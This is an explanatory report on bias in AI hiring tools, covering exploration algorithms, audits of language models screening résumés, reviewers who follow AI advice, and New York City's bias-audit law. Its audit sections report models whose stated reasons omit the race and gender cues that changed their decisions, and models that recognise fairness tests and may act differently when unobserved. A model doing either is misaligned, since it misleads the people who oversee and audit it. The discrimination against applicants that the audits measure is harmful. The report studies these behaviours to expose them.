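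A bigger obstacle for hiring tools is that only employees have performance ratings. *Hiring as Exploration*, by the economists Li, Raymond and Bergman, used the records of a Fortune 500 firm that rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone. Of the 48,719 applications in the training data, only 296 had a performance rating. The economists considered this too few to build an accurate model, so they trained on whether interviewed applicants were hired. That outcome again depends on the decisions of the firm's managers, as well as on whether the applicant accepts.

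### An algorithm that explores

Selective labels create a further problem for such a tool. If a firm rarely interviews people with a certain background, it learns little about them, and a model trained on its records has little reason to recommend them. *Hiring as Exploration* tests an algorithm that gives extra credit to such applicants:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

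The uncertainty term is larger for applicants whose features are rare in the training data. Suppose the only feature is an unusual degree, held by 10 of 1,000 past interviewees, and the predicted chance of being hired is 0.10 for everyone. The paper's formula adds 0.62 for an applicant with the degree and 0.01 for anyone else. After the firm interviews 90 more people with the degree, the 0.62 falls to 0.19. If those people did badly, the predicted chance for applicants with the degree falls as well, and the algorithm stops favouring them.

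The economists compared this algorithm with a standard one that used only the predicted chance. Both algorithms chose from the 39,947 applications the firm received between January 2018 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Both selected as many people as the firm's recruiters had interviewed.

| | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired if interviewed |
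|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13% | 34% | not estimated |
| Chosen by recruiters | 9% | 34% | 10% |
| Chosen by the standard algorithm | 4% | 41% | 32% |
| Chosen by the exploring algorithm | 24% | 38% | 27% |

The standard algorithm more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic people but raised the share of women, so training on past outcomes does not always produce Amazon's result. A likely reason is that, in the firm's records for the whole period, women were about a third of both applicants and hires, while Black and Hispanic people were 13% of applicants and under 5% of hires.

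The exploring algorithm's choices were still more diverse than the recruiters' when it had no access to race, ethnicity or gender, with Black and Hispanic people making up 14% of them. A standard algorithm with a racial quota did much worse on quality, with only about 10% of its choices likely to be hired. The economists think this is because the quota required a fixed number of minority candidates in every batch of applications, however strong the batch was.

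The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because recruiters never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms chose. The economists inferred those applicants' chances of being hired from interviewed applicants with similar files. This works if recruiters had no useful information beyond the files, which is plausible because they screened applicants without meeting them. The firm also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones. If recruiters had been good at spotting quality that the files didn't show, the strict recruiters' choices should have done better.

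The test is weaker than a live trial because the algorithms could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also interviewed. Neither algorithm showed signs of learning over the 16 months. Exploration corrects for missing outcomes, but not for any prejudice in the managers' final decisions.

### Hiring data from 2025 and 2026

An algorithm that copies managers' preferences can also undermine later attempts to correct its results. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) examines a common policy that requires an algorithm to shortlist equal numbers of men and women. Suppose 70 men and 30 women of similar ability apply, the algorithm shortlists the top ten of each, and a manager hires ten people. If the manager ranks applicants exactly as the algorithm does, the hires will be about seven men and three women, the same as without the policy. If the two rankings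 are unrelated, the manager will hire about five of each.

Simulations using nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms matched this prediction. Equal shortlists did little to increase the number of women hired when the algorithm's criteria closely matched the manager's. Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose an algorithm that looks for candidates whom managers would probably overlook but who are competitive by the managers' standards. In the simulations, it increased the number of women hired with little loss of quality.

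*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of a deployed system, covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games made by the company pymetrics, whose models then recommended them or not. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database.

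With this design, a group that is underrepresented among current staff can receive lower scores even if nobody rejected its members unfairly. Suppose 90 of 100 employees are white and 10 are Black, while the 100 comparison profiles belong to 75 white and 25 Black people. The share labelled "employee" is then 55% for white people and 29% for Black people, and a model can use any feature of the games that correlates with race to predict that label. Pymetrics tried to remove this bias from each model before using it.

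Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold in US guidelines. But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and Bommasani and colleagues found a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. Only 40% of applicants had reported their race, and the study doesn't establish how much of the disparity came from using current employees as the label.

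When many employers use one vendor's models, their rejections also become less independent. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, more than expected by chance. In simulations, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

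## Language models that screen résumés

Pymetrics trained a separate model for each job, using data on that employer's staff. A large language model such as GPT or Claude doesn't need this training. An employer can give it a job posting and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. The model answers without having been trained on labels such as "hired". *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that these models learn from large collections of internet text, which contain stereotypes and past inequalities, rather than from one company's hiring records.

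Developers mostly keep secret the text that language models first learn from, and even a complete copy would be hard to audit. The text isn't a table of applicants and outcomes, so it has no base rates to compare. Later training can also weaken or reverse what a model learned from it. Existing software for auditing datasets doesn't solve these problems. *FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) offers 14 checks for the test sets and scoring tools that researchers use to evaluate language models, but none for the training text. Auditors therefore usually test the models' outputs.

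### The paired-résumé test

The usual test is to give the model two versions of a résumé that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership. Economists developed it to study employers. For a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with distinctively White names got callbacks 9.7% of the time, about 50% more often than those with distinctively Black names (6.5%).

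In an experiment published in 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives the experiment's gap as 2.1 points in favour of White names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives it as 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

When a model answers yes or no, the gap is the difference between the two selection rates. With paired résumés, this equals

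gap = (pairs where only the White version gets a yes − pairs where only the Black version does) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs of résumés. It accepts both versions in 600 pairs, rejects both in 340, accepts only the White version in 40 and accepts only the Black version in 20. The selection rates are 64% and 62%, so the gap is 2 points. The impact ratio is 0.97, far above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. If the name made no difference, the 60 split decisions should divide about evenly, and a statistical test checks whether they do. When the output is a score or a salary, the gap is the average difference within pairs.

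Unlike most of the methods described so far, this test doesn't need a correct label for who would do the job well, because both versions of the résumé describe the same work history. But it can detect only a reaction to the detail that changes. If a model marks people down for career breaks, both versions lose the same number of points, and the test shows no gap even though more women than men have such breaks.

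### Early results

The first audits of language models contradicted one another. Two tested the same version of ChatGPT 3.5 on résumé screening. According to *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, one found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which rank résumés by how closely each résumé's embedding matches the job description's. They found that the models favored White-associated names over Black-associated names in 85% of the tests, with the strongest bias against Black men. The models favored women's names over men's in only 11%. These are percentages of tests, so they don't show how large the preferences were.

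Other audits found a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark, JobFair, in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. A 2025 study of about 361,000 résumés found that a GPT model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes these differences as mild, at 1% to 2%.

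### The largest audits of 2025 and 2026

Later studies used more material and still disagree. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) gave models real job postings and asked them to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for a callback. Karvonen and Marks asked for a yes-or-no decision on real résumés and added details about actual companies. Gao and colleagues also asked for a yes-or-no decision, using 6,006 real postings and names from the field experiments. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran had models rate, accept or rank applicants for jobs and loans, and patients for emergency care. Keita and colleagues asked for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation.

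| Study | Models | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Gets the Callback?* | Several mid-sized open models | 332,044 job postings | Most favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs |
| Karvonen and Marks | Three commercial, four open | 111 résumés from information technology | Gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female applicants once the prompt was realistic |
| Gao and colleagues | 14, released 2023–2026 | 24,024 Black–White pairs per model | The 2023 model favoured White and male names; later ones favoured Black and female names or showed no clear gap |
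| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five from 2026 | 40,726 requests | No gap remained significant after correction for the number of tests |
| Keita and colleagues | Five, including GPT-3.5 | 2,484 résumés in 12 versions each | Salary estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher for male versions |

### Model versions

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between models. In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023 accepted only the version with a White name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the version with a Black name in 443. That gap of 2.1 percentage points is about the same as the overall gap among employers. The model also favoured men by 1.9 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, although two of these results could be due to chance, given the number of models tested. The other four had no clear gap. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results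 favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

OpenAI's models favoured White names by 2.1 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.6 points in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026. Gao and colleagues suggest that the company's later training first overcorrected the prejudice in the text and then became more accurate. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they had only one model from 2023. Release date can't fully explain the differences between models, because two Meta models from 2024 had gaps of 3.0 points for the smaller model and 0.2 points for the larger one.

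### The wording of the request

Karvonen and Marks show that the same model can pass or fail a bias test depending on what else is in the prompt. They always included an instruction not to discriminate and averaged their results over four versions of it. With a simple prompt, the four open models had racial gaps below 2 points. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small's gap went from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the company was Meta.

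Small changes had unpredictable effects. The gap in the three commercial models disappeared when they had to explain their reasoning before answering, and returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. Removing the praise of diversity from Meta's description left the gap about the same size, although that praise had seemed a likely cause.

The models' explanations did not reveal their bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decisions on 63 résumés changed when the applicant's race or gender was changed. None of its explanations for those decisions mentioned race or gender. An employer who checks for bias by reading a model's explanations could therefore miss a large gap.

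Deleting names would not have solved the problem. When the researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges. College was a proxy for race here. In Amazon's ranker it was reportedly a proxy for gender, and graduates of women's colleges were penalised rather than favoured.

A more effective remedy was to change the model's internal calculations. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists over texts about White people and texts about Black people, and used the difference between the averages as a "race direction". They then moved every résumé to the midpoint along that direction:

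corrected numbers = original numbers − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If White texts average 4 on this scale and Black texts average 2, the correction moves a résumé at 3.8 down to the midpoint, 3. With the same correction for gender, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting tested. The correction also reduced the bias from college names, which supports the idea that the models were inferring race from them. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also requires access to the model's internals, which employers who use a commercial model over the internet don't normally have.

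The wording of a job posting also affects how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that "agentic" language, the assertive style associated with leadership, lowered women's scores. "Communal" language, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed this. Wording that hinted at exclusion lowered the scores of non-White candidates. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (every comparison goes the same way), the effect was 0.31 for agentic language on women and 0.65 to 0.76 for exclusionary language on non-White candidates. However, most of the bias came from an explicit label stating the candidate's group, which real résumés rarely include.

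### What the model has to produce

A model can favour women in one task and men in another. Keita and colleagues found that all five models they tested gave higher salary estimates for men, whether the prompt asked the model to act as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert. With GPT-4o mini as the ordinary recruiter, the estimate for the male version averaged $899 more. The model's top five recommended jobs also differed between the two versions, and on average only about 37% of the jobs on either list were on both. The lists for men tilted slightly towards management.

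These estimates can't be compared directly with the callback results, because the two versions differed in more than the name. The female version might describe an "empathetic" professional and "people manager", while the male version might describe a "decisive" professional and "technical lead". An employer could reasonably treat some of that wording as information about what job a person can do.

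Keita and colleagues therefore repeated the test with four models on 300 résumés, using the same descriptions in both versions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models when the models acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where this effect was clear, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions produced the rest. Because the models tested include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, the study is weak evidence about newer ones.

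### Names and other cues

An audit can miss bias if the model doesn't identify the group that a résumé is meant to signal. Keita and colleagues checked this by asking four models to identify the group on 504 versions. The models identified the intended group almost every time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but for only 48% of Native American and 8% of White versions. In most of the remaining cases, they answered that they could not tell. A small gap between White and Native American versions in an audit could therefore mean that the model treated both groups equally or that it did not identify either applicant's race.

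Adding more cues to a résumé makes the group clearer but can also introduce differences other than race. In the same study, each racial group had its own sentence about memberships and, for some groups, a language. Speaking another language can be a qualification, so a difference in results between those groups might not be due to race. Names have a similar weakness, since they also suggest a person's income and education.

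### When the model recognises a test

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether an audit's format could explain the conflicting results. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and emergency care, using five recent models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

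In hiring, Black names got ratings 0.05 points higher than White names on a scale from 1 to 5, but this difference was not significant after correction. The difference in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

When the models saw four copies of one application under different names, they ranked all four equal every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of special care about race. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models volunteered that it was a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The transparent version of the test is therefore nearly useless, because a model that recognises it may behave differently when screening real applicants.

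The researchers therefore disguised the comparison. Each set contained four applications of different quality, and across many sets every racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position on the list. The models' output identified the task as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2% of the time. The disguised rankings showed no clear racial gap, and additional hiring data ruled out a penalty as large as the one in the study of charitable aid. The advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any racial or gender difference the researchers measured in the rankings.

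Vohra and Ravikiran also caught a mistake of their own, which is easy to make when an audit samples from its matched pairs. When they reworded the instructions, the gap seemed to move by 0.32 points against Black applicants. But in that smaller sample, the Black and White names were on different applications, and the applications with White names were better. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the change shrank to 0.01.

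Vohra and Ravikiran found little or no name bias in the models they tested, but they kept their prompts minimal, based their hiring test on only 12 applications and switched off the models' reasoning where they could. Their result doesn't contradict that of Karvonen and Marks, who used older models and much richer prompts. An employer who adds a company description and a hiring quota to the prompt would have to test again.

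### Online text and the résumés a model writes

Audits of outputs can show a gap without showing where it came from. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) comes closest to connecting a corpus with hiring. The researchers studied whether online material depicts women as younger than men. Studies of stereotypes often lack a factual reference, but this one had US census data, which show no systematic age difference between working women and men.

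Women were younger than men, on average, across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Among celebrities on the film site IMDb, the gap was 6.5 years. To study text, the researchers used GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model whose internals are public. They measured how closely it associated each of 3,495 occupations and social roles with men or women and with youth or older age. The model strongly tended to link the roles it associated with men, such as chairman of the board, with older age (a correlation of 0.87). Eight other language models showed similar patterns.

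The researchers then asked GPT-4o mini to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The applicants it invented for female names were 1.6 years younger than those for male names and had 0.9 years less experience. It also scored résumés out of 100. Scores rose with age, by 0.04 points more per year for men than for women, or 1.2 points more over 30 years. Older men had the highest scores, but young women scored above young men.

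The résumés resemble the online material, but the study doesn't show that the material caused the resemblance. GPT-2 was trained mainly on Reddit and pages linked there. GPT-4o mini was trained on other data and then had further training. OpenAI has not published that data, so nobody outside the company can check whether it contained the same associations.

The two measurements also make different comparisons. The correlation in GPT-2 compares roles with each other, while the résumé gap compares men and women in the same occupation. The correlation would be high if people simply wrote about old chairmen and young female secretaries, even if their writing showed no age gap between men and women in the same job. The images are a closer match to the résumé gap, because they show women as younger than men within an occupation, but GPT-4o mini's résumés are text.

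The scores are further removed from real hiring. The model scored résumés that it had written itself, and the applicants differed in both age and experience, so this was not a paired test. The prompts also required a date of birth, which applicants in the United States usually leave out.

Showing that the training text is the cause would require training the same model twice, once on the original text and once on text with the age difference removed, and comparing the résumés. Ceccon and colleagues could do this with tabular data because retraining a small model takes little compute. Guilbeault and colleagues leave the causes to future research. In one experiment, they varied human participants' exposure to online material. Participants who searched Google for pictures of an occupation and chose one of a woman estimated the average age in that occupation as 1.75 years lower than a control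 group did.

### Whether human reviewers correct the model

Many employers rely on staff to catch a model's mistakes. In one survey, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review (cited in University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard with 528 people recruited online. Each participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates. Two were White men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was unqualified and served as an attention check. Anyone who avoided him had to choose either both White candidates and one of the other two, or one White candidate and both of the others.

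Participants first chose without advice and then with recommendations that the researchers had made up. The "moderate" bias matched the preferences of real embedding models, or reversed them. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| Simulated AI advice | Share of advice favouring White candidates | Participants who picked both White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| No racial preference | 50% | 49% |
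| Moderate preference for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate preference for non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the system's recommendations were moderately biased, reviewers' choices showed almost exactly the same bias, whichever group it favoured. They resisted extreme bias only slightly, following the recommendations 85% to 91% of the time across high- and low-status jobs. Even reviewers who rated the advice as poor changed their choices. For high-status jobs, they were 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates when the system recommended only non-White candidates.

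Following the advice may have been more reasonable than the experiment makes it look. The four candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could use a recommendation to break a tie without harming the imaginary employer. The study doesn't show whether reviewers would choose a worse candidate because a system recommended him. Most participants also had little or no reason to know the job well, and without advice they treated the groups equally, unlike employers in the field experiments. Still, real shortlists often contain several similar candidates, and a reviewer who sees only a few at a time has no way to notice that the system consistently favors one group.

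Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing. This seemed to raise the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Reviewers may choose more fairly when they search for candidates themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* found that recruiters who searched the CV database of a real recruitment platform by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and that more deliberation made the results fairer. Those recruiters formed their own view of the candidates, whereas Wilson and colleagues' participants saw the résumés and the recommendations together. An employer could apply both findings by having reviewers choose before they see the model's advice, and then checking the final selections by group.

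## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies to screen people for jobs or promotions with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. They must also publish the results. The test is an outcome audit that compares the tool's selections by group, and the law doesn't require anyone to examine the training data.

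### Which tools and auditors qualify

The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since 5 July 2023. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, a phrase that the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer who gives a résumé score and a recruiter's rating equal weight, provided the score never overrules the recruiter. It also doesn't cover an employer whose software applies a points table that people drew up by hand, because a computer must have helped choose the inputs and their weights.

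The Department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that the law does not apply to searching a résumé bank or inviting people to apply. In practice, each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool.

The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. Auditors need no licence or approval. A vendor may commission an audit of its own tool, but the employer is responsible for making sure one exists.

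The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the audit date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their rates and impact ratios, the number of people whose race or sex is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, with instructions for requesting an alternative selection process, though it need not offer one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

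### Selection rates and scoring rates

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool sorts people, a group's selection rate is the share of its members in a given class. The rule illustrates this with an invented résumé screener. These are four of its seven racial and ethnic groups:

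| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

The Hispanic row is wrong. The rule's breakdown by race and sex lists 205 Hispanic men and 190 Hispanic women. The tool selected 172 of these 395 applicants, a rate of 44% and a ratio of 0.84, about the same as for Black applicants. The other rows agree with the breakdown.

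Many tools give scores and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the sample's median, and divides it by the highest group's scoring rate. This ratio can miss a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, a ratio of 0.33. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median unrealistic for this reason and recommend reporting disparities at every point in the range of scores.

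### The four-fifths rule

The usual benchmark for an impact ratio, 0.8, comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, federal enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, has called this "merely a rule of thumb", and it was never a binding legal standard. The EEOC (2026) notes that under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, it can make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

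The rule of thumb may soon lose the EEOC's support as well. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the office objected that they allow liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer probably intended. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule rescinding them in November 2026, effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. The guidelines stand until a final rule removes them, and the EEOC says its withdrawal would not affect how other agencies use them.

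The city's calculation would survive because the city's own rule defines it, but its categories are less secure. The law takes them from the EEO-1, a form on which tens of thousands of companies report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the form, and on 8 December it voted to drop the requirement, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026). Lawyers may now dispute which groups a New York audit must cover.

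Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and applicants can sue under them, as in the case against Workday.

### Why sample size matters

An impact ratio doesn't show how easily chance could have produced it. Compare two audits:

| | Small audit | Large audit |
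|---|---|---|
| Group 1 selected | 50 of 100 | 5,000 of 10,000 |
| Group 2 selected | 38 of 100 | 4,500 of 10,000 |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Gap in selection rates | 12 points | 5 points |
| *z* | 1.7 | 7.1 |

The last row divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce:

*z* = gap ÷ √[*p* × (1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p* is the selection rate for both groups together, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. In the small audit, *p* is 0.44 and the standard error is 0.070, so *z* is 0.12 ÷ 0.070 = 1.7. This is below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time. In the large audit, the standard error is 0.007, so such a gap would almost never appear by chance.

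The four-fifths rule therefore flags the small audit, where the evidence of a disparity is weak, and clears the large one, where it is overwhelming. If the second group had been selected at the first group's rate, 500 more of its members would have gone forward in the large audit, compared with 12 in the small one.

Even a fair tool will often have an impact ratio below 0.8 in a small sample. If every candidate has a 50% chance of being selected and there are two groups of 100 people, the ratio will be below 0.8 about one time in nine. With 20 people in each group, it will be that low nearly half the time.

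This problem is common in the city's audits because they combine sex with race and ethnicity, which makes 14 groups. In another hypothetical example from the rule, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Each group has between 4 and 20 members, and ten of the groups have ratios below 0.8. The 16 Hispanic men and the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men share the highest scoring rate, 75%. Three of those four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median. If the fourth had too, the top rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75 without any change in their own results.

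An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. A group of four people in an audit of 168 is just over the limit and must be included, but in a large audit the exemption can remove a group with hundreds of members, enough for a useful estimate. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors often gave no ratios for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and Native American applicants.

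### Testing that adapts to the size of the group

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes choosing the statistical method according to group size. For large groups, it uses a Wald test, which compares the gap with its standard error, much as the calculation above does. For small groups, where that test is unreliable, it uses Bayesian inference. The analyst starts with a range of plausible selection rates, updates it with the observed counts and reports the resulting range.

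The rule's résumé example includes 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selected seven. Their impact ratio, which compares their selection rate with the 52% rate for White men, the most selected group, is 0.79, just below four-fifths. Selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.90. If the analyst starts by treating every selection rate as equally likely, the updated 95% range for these women's selection rate is 22% to 64%, which gives an impact ratio from about 0.4 to 1.2. An auditor who reported this range would correctly show that 17 people are too few to determine whether the ratio is below four-fifths.

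The method also gives the smallest disparity a test could detect at a given group size. If about half of each group is selected, a gap must reach about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant with 100 people per group, but only about 1.4 points with 10,000. Printing this limit beside each ratio would stop readers from taking "no significant difference" in a small group as proof of fairness.

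Statistical significance doesn't determine how large a gap is acceptable. A big enough sample will make a gap of half a point significant, so a regulator would still need to judge the size of the gap separately. New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set neither a limit on the gap nor a requirement for significance. Its rules let an auditor use data that doesn't come from real use of the tool if the real records are too few for a "statistically significant bias audit".

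### Data from other employers

An audit may combine records from several employers who use the same tool, even if the records cover different types of jobs. An employer can rely on the combined result if it contributed some of its own records or has never used the tool before.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose one employer's tool selects half of its 4,500 male applicants and half of its 4,500 female applicants. A smaller employer uses the same tool with a different cut-off and selects 250 of 500 men but only 125 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.50. The pooled selection rates are 50% for men and 47.5% for women, so the smaller employer can publish a ratio of 0.95.

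Pooling data across employers can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose one employer selects 60% of its 800 male and 200 female applicants, and another selects 20% of its 200 male and 800 female applicants. Each selects men and women at the same rate, but together they select 52% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.54. In the pymetrics records that Bommasani and colleagues studied, pooling hid many gaps. The ratio was 0.90 across all positions but below 0.8 for many individual jobs.

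Readers of the published audits usually can't tell which of these has happened. Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and often couldn't determine how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. They couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits. Several audits of HireVue's tools, posted by companies including JetBlue and Pfizer, shared so many identical numbers that they seemed to report the same analysis.

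If an employer has too few records, the auditor may use test data instead, and there are no rules about how to produce it. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. One of those audits used a random number generator to produce its applicants' scores. Random scores give ratios near 1 in any large sample, regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

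Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, and some employers never ask. The auditor has to leave these people out of the ratios and report how many there are. In 83% of the 116 audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several audits the people left out far outnumbered those included.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could move each ratio. They assumed first that everyone of unknown race belonged to the group in question and that the tool had rejected them all, then that it had selected them all:

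lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

The rule's résumé example leaves out 250 people. If all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 ÷ 640 = 27% if none of the 250 were selected and 420 ÷ 640 = 66% if all were. If the White rate stays at 52%, the published ratio of 0.84 could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

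In the real audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 by this calculation. This is a worst case, since the missing applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When the researchers instead divided them among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

They recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate among people of unknown race, which every employer could calculate. This would narrow the range considerably. If the tool had selected 120 of the 250 missing people, the lowest possible rate for Black applicants would be 170 ÷ 520, or 33%, which assumes that of the missing people, all 130 who were rejected were Black and the rest were not. The highest would be 290 ÷ 510, or 57%, which assumes the reverse. The ratio would lie between 0.63 and 1.10.

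The Department does not allow auditors to fill in missing data by inferring race or sex, for example from names. The ban has some merit, because such guesses are wrong more often for some groups than for others and would add a new distortion to the audit. But it also leaves an employer who never asks about race with no usable records of its own, so the employer may use test data instead. An employer who asks and gets few answers can therefore have a worse-looking audit than if it had not asked.

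### What the audit leaves out

Unlike the dataset measures that Ceccon and colleagues tested, an impact ratio doesn't show why a tool favours one group. A low ratio could come from biased labels in the training data, from proxies, or from a real difference in qualifications between groups of applicants, and the law doesn't require the auditor to find out which. An applicant can ask in writing for the type and source of the data collected for the tool, but not for an assessment of whether past decisions distorted that data.

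The audit also does not test whether the tool predicts job performance. A program that picked applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample but would be useless for hiring, while a tool with a ratio of 0.75 might measure a skill that the job needs. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the question to ask of any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. The 1978 guidelines also cover this, setting out how employers can show that a procedure with an adverse impact is nonetheless related to the job, but New York adopted the guidelines' arithmetic without that step.

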